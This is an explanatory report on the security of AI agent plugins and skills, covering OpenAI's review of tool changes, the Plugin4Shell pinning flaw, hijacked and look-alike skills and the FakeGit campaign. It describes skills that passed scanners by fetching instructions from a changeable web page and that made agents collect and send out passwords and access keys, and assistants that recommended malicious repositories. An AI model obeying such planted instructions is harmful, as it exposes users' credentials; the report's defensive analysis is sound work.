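| Change on the server | What the scan does | What users get if the changed search fails the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `create_note` | Makes it available once it passes automated checks | The new tool, if it has passed |
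| Changes `search` so that it accepts a folder | Keeps the old definition until the new one passes | The old search, without the folder option |
| Deletes `archive_note` | Removes it immediately | No archive tool |

Deletion needs no check because it only removes a tool. The other two changes could give the model new abilities or instructions, so they have to wait for a check. OpenAI judges each tool separately, so a problem with the search tool doesn't delay an acceptable `create_note`. An incomplete check doesn't count as approval, even if it has found nothing wrong.

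If OpenAI holds a change back, the developer can correct the tool and request a new scan. The developer can also appeal to the review team, which pauses automatic updates until the appeal is over. While the change is held back, the server has to keep working with the old definition, or users' calls may fail.

This closes a gap in the 2023 review process, when some changed descriptions could reach the model without approval. Developers also no longer have to resubmit the whole plugin when they improve one tool. Changes to skills and the plugin's listing still require a new package and another review.

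### Why the scan can miss a change in behaviour

OpenAI keeps the approved definition of each tool but no copy of the server's code. When ChatGPT calls a tool, the request goes to the developer's live server, so any change on that server takes effect immediately, before a scan could detect it.

Suppose the developer of the notes plugin changes the server so that it also sends every search to an advertising company. The tool still has the same name, description and inputs, and it returns the same notes. The next daily scan would compare the definitions and find no difference. More frequent scans would not help, because the change is in code that OpenAI doesn't see.

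A developer can similarly update the web page that a plugin displays inside ChatGPT without a new scan, as long as the page's address stays the same and the update is compatible with the approved version. But changes to the list of domains that the page may contact have to pass the automated checks.

OpenAI could review such changes if it hosted plugins' code itself, as Iqbal and colleagues had recommended. Hosting would work for a small file-conversion tool but would be much harder for an airline or a bank, whose plugin depends on the company's own large systems. For such services, OpenAI relies on developers to follow its rules, on users to report problems, and on its power to remove a plugin without notice.

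Skills are easier to control because the model reads the copy in the package, which the developer can't change without uploading a new package. But a skill can instruct the model to open a web page and follow what it finds there, and that page can change after someone has vetted the skill. Anthropic's documentation warns about this, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

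### Plugins installed from code repositories

Many coding agents can install a plugin directly from a repository, an online collection of a project's files and their history, in which case the user often has to check the plugin. Red Hat (2026), a company that sells open-source software, examined Claude Code plugins and found that each component has all the user's permissions. A user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever version is in the repository at that moment, so one malicious change can affect everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

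A plugin's skill may start a command that runs a script, which then contacts an MCP server. According to Red Hat, the user consents only to installing the plugin, not to any of these steps.

Li, Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about skills in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Two of the most serious weaknesses, they argue, are that users' approval lasts after they give it once and that marketplaces don't require a security review. In their view, small improvements can't remove these weaknesses because they are part of how the system works.

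A marketplace can reduce the risk by pinning a plugin, which means recording an identifier for the exact version it reviewed. The agent should then install only that version. The table compares this with OpenAI's directory and with an unpinned plugin.

| Where the plugin comes from | Check before installation | What happens when the developer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public directory | Verified publisher, automated scans and OpenAI's review | New packages need review, tool definitions need automated checks, and server code can change freely |
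| A marketplace that pins plugins | The marketplace's review of one version | The agent should keep the reviewed version until the marketplace approves another |
| A repository without pinning | Whatever the user checks | The next installation gets the changed version |

Pinning protects the code in the package better than a daily scan would, because a change has no effect until someone approves it. But security fixes have to wait for approval too, and a pinned plugin can still contact a remote server, whose code the pin doesn't cover.

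ChatGPT is partly connected to this system, because workspace administrators can import a whole catalogue of plugins from a GitHub repository and have ChatGPT update them daily. A company that does this has to control who can edit the repository, because a change there could reach its employees within a day. By default, members of Enterprise workspaces can use plugins but can't upload them or create ones with MCP servers.

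### Plugin4Shell: the reviewed version was not always the one installed

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR showed that four widely used coding agents requested the reviewed version of a pinned plugin but did not check that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore have replaced the reviewed code while the agent still reported the approved version.

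This could also have affected plugins people had already installed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a new version, the agent might have installed different code without the user doing anything.

AIR found the flaw in May, built working demonstrations for all four agents and told the companies in June. The table lists their responses as of 21 September 2026, based on Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, and Help Net Security.

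| Product | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

To fix this, the agent has to compare each plugin it downloads with the approved version and stop if the two differ. Constantin describes this as a one-line change. The comparison has to happen in the agent because a marketplace can't check what ends up on the user's computer.

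GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its hosting service already prevents the substitution. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' objection that Copilot also supports repositories on other services. GitHub's answer therefore covers many Copilot users but not all, and it doesn't help users of Gemini CLI, where the flaw takes a different form. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use this kind of pinning.

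AIR writes that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but that figure describes how widely people use the four products. Far fewer people were in immediate danger, because an attacker also needed control of the repository behind a plugin the victim had installed. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of AI agents, which is debatable because the PluginLab flaw of 2023 had also spread through a shared supplier.

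The flaw was still serious because a company's employees could have received unreviewed code even if the company had reviewed every plugin and pinned the reviewed version, as the security model required.

### AIR's figures for malicious and hijacked skills

AIR cites two earlier projects to show that attackers could get control of a plugin or skill in the first place. In one, it published a malicious skill that it says gave it control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill passed the security scanners because the submitted files were clean and the instructions were on a web page that AIR could change later.

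AIR ran this research demonstration on agents that belonged to other people. Iqbal and colleagues had avoided such a test in 2023 to protect real users. AIR's approach gives more direct evidence about how a skill spreads, but it exposed people who had not agreed to take part.

The other project, which AIR calls SkillJacking, concerned skills already in use. AIR reports that 925 of them were hijacked when someone took over their repositories, and that this affected 134,000 agents. Help Net Security uses the word "reaching" for the same total.

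Neither account explains how AIR counted those agents. The total could be installations, computers that contacted a server or an estimate from download figures, which can differ greatly. It is not a count of people who lost data. It is also unclear whether criminals took over the 925 skills or AIR did so as a test, because Help Net Security writes both that AIR "demonstrated" such takeovers and that it found hijacked skills. Until this is clear, the 925 figure is better evidence of how many skills had weak protection than of how much crime took place.

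AIR's commercial interests are another reason for caution. The Next Web points out that the figure of 26,000 comes from AIR alone and that the company is launching its own managed marketplace for skills. In its report on Plugin4Shell, AIR also mentions that customers of its marketplace were not affected. Anthropic and OpenAI both released fixes for the flaw, so the evidence that it exists doesn't come from AIR alone.

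### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Criminals have also attacked these marketplaces. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry of skills owned by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied existing skills and published them under very similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but after many people had installed them, the attackers added instructions that made agents collect passwords and access keys and send them out.

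One family of these skills was installed more than 1.7 million times. This is the number of installations, not people, and it may include many from when the skills were still harmless. Zenity Labs could not say how many people lost data. It also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty packages whose names the attackers had apparently reserved for later.

A check at first publication would have passed the harmless copies. The missing control was an effective review of each later version, which OpenAI requires for skills in its public directory. A check for names very similar to those of popular skills might also have caught some copies earlier.

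Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs had identified, but copies that people had already installed stayed on their computers until they deleted them. OpenAI can cut off a plugin that uses a remote MCP server for everyone, because ChatGPT's calls to the server go through OpenAI's systems. It has less control over files that a user has installed by hand.

After several malicious campaigns, ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, added two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the change to findings published in February 2026. ClawHub now blocks downloads of skills that the scanners flag as malicious. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, and OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them.

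The five skills are only the ones that Unit 42 noticed, so there may be more. Scanners also disagree about what is dangerous. The Next Web cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that at least one of them had flagged. A marketplace that relies on a single scanner may therefore miss much of what another would find, but if it blocks every skill that any scanner flags, it will probably reject many harmless ones.

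Malicious skills seem to be a small share of the total. HackerNoobTips summarises a February 2026 study that examined 98,380 skills in two community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. At that rate, someone who installed 50 skills at random would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, but people don't choose at random, and the attackers on skills.sh imitated popular skills.

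### Fakes outside the marketplaces

Some attackers avoid marketplace reviews by publishing malicious code on GitHub and waiting for people, or their AI assistants, to find it. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories from a campaign called FakeGit, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that the campaign peaked in April 2026 and spread software that steals passwords and active sign-ins.

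By July, files in about 200 of the repositories had more than 14 million downloads in total. That figure covers the whole campaign, including fakes unrelated to AI, and may include repeat downloads by the same person or program. More than 600 listings for the repositories also appeared in public registries of AI tools. Some registries had copied the attackers' project pages automatically, including the malicious download links.

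Island also tested whether AI assistants would recommend the fakes from this real campaign. When asked for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both named the same malicious repository as their first choice. For another request, Claude Code recommended a legitimate skill but included installation instructions from a malicious repository in the same answer. In other runs, it looked at that repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

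These tests show that OpenAI's directory can be bypassed, though not how often assistants make such mistakes. A user who asks ChatGPT for a tool may assume the answer comes from a reviewed list when ChatGPT has searched the open web. Island advises companies to keep their own catalogue of reviewed skills and servers, and to try new ones in a sandbox first.

On 26 November 2026, AIR reported another such campaign, which it named TrojanPony, in which attackers hid malicious code in fake copies of popular coding skills. The code stole developers' access credentials and used them to infect other software projects, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (自由時報, 2026). The campaign affected 487 GitHub repositories.

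Deleting the bad skill therefore doesn't undo all the damage. Stolen credentials keep working, and an infected project can pass the code on to people who never installed the skill. Island advises FakeGit victims to disconnect the computer from the network and cancel active sign-ins, OAuth grants and access keys, because changing a password alone doesn't end a session that a thief has already taken over.
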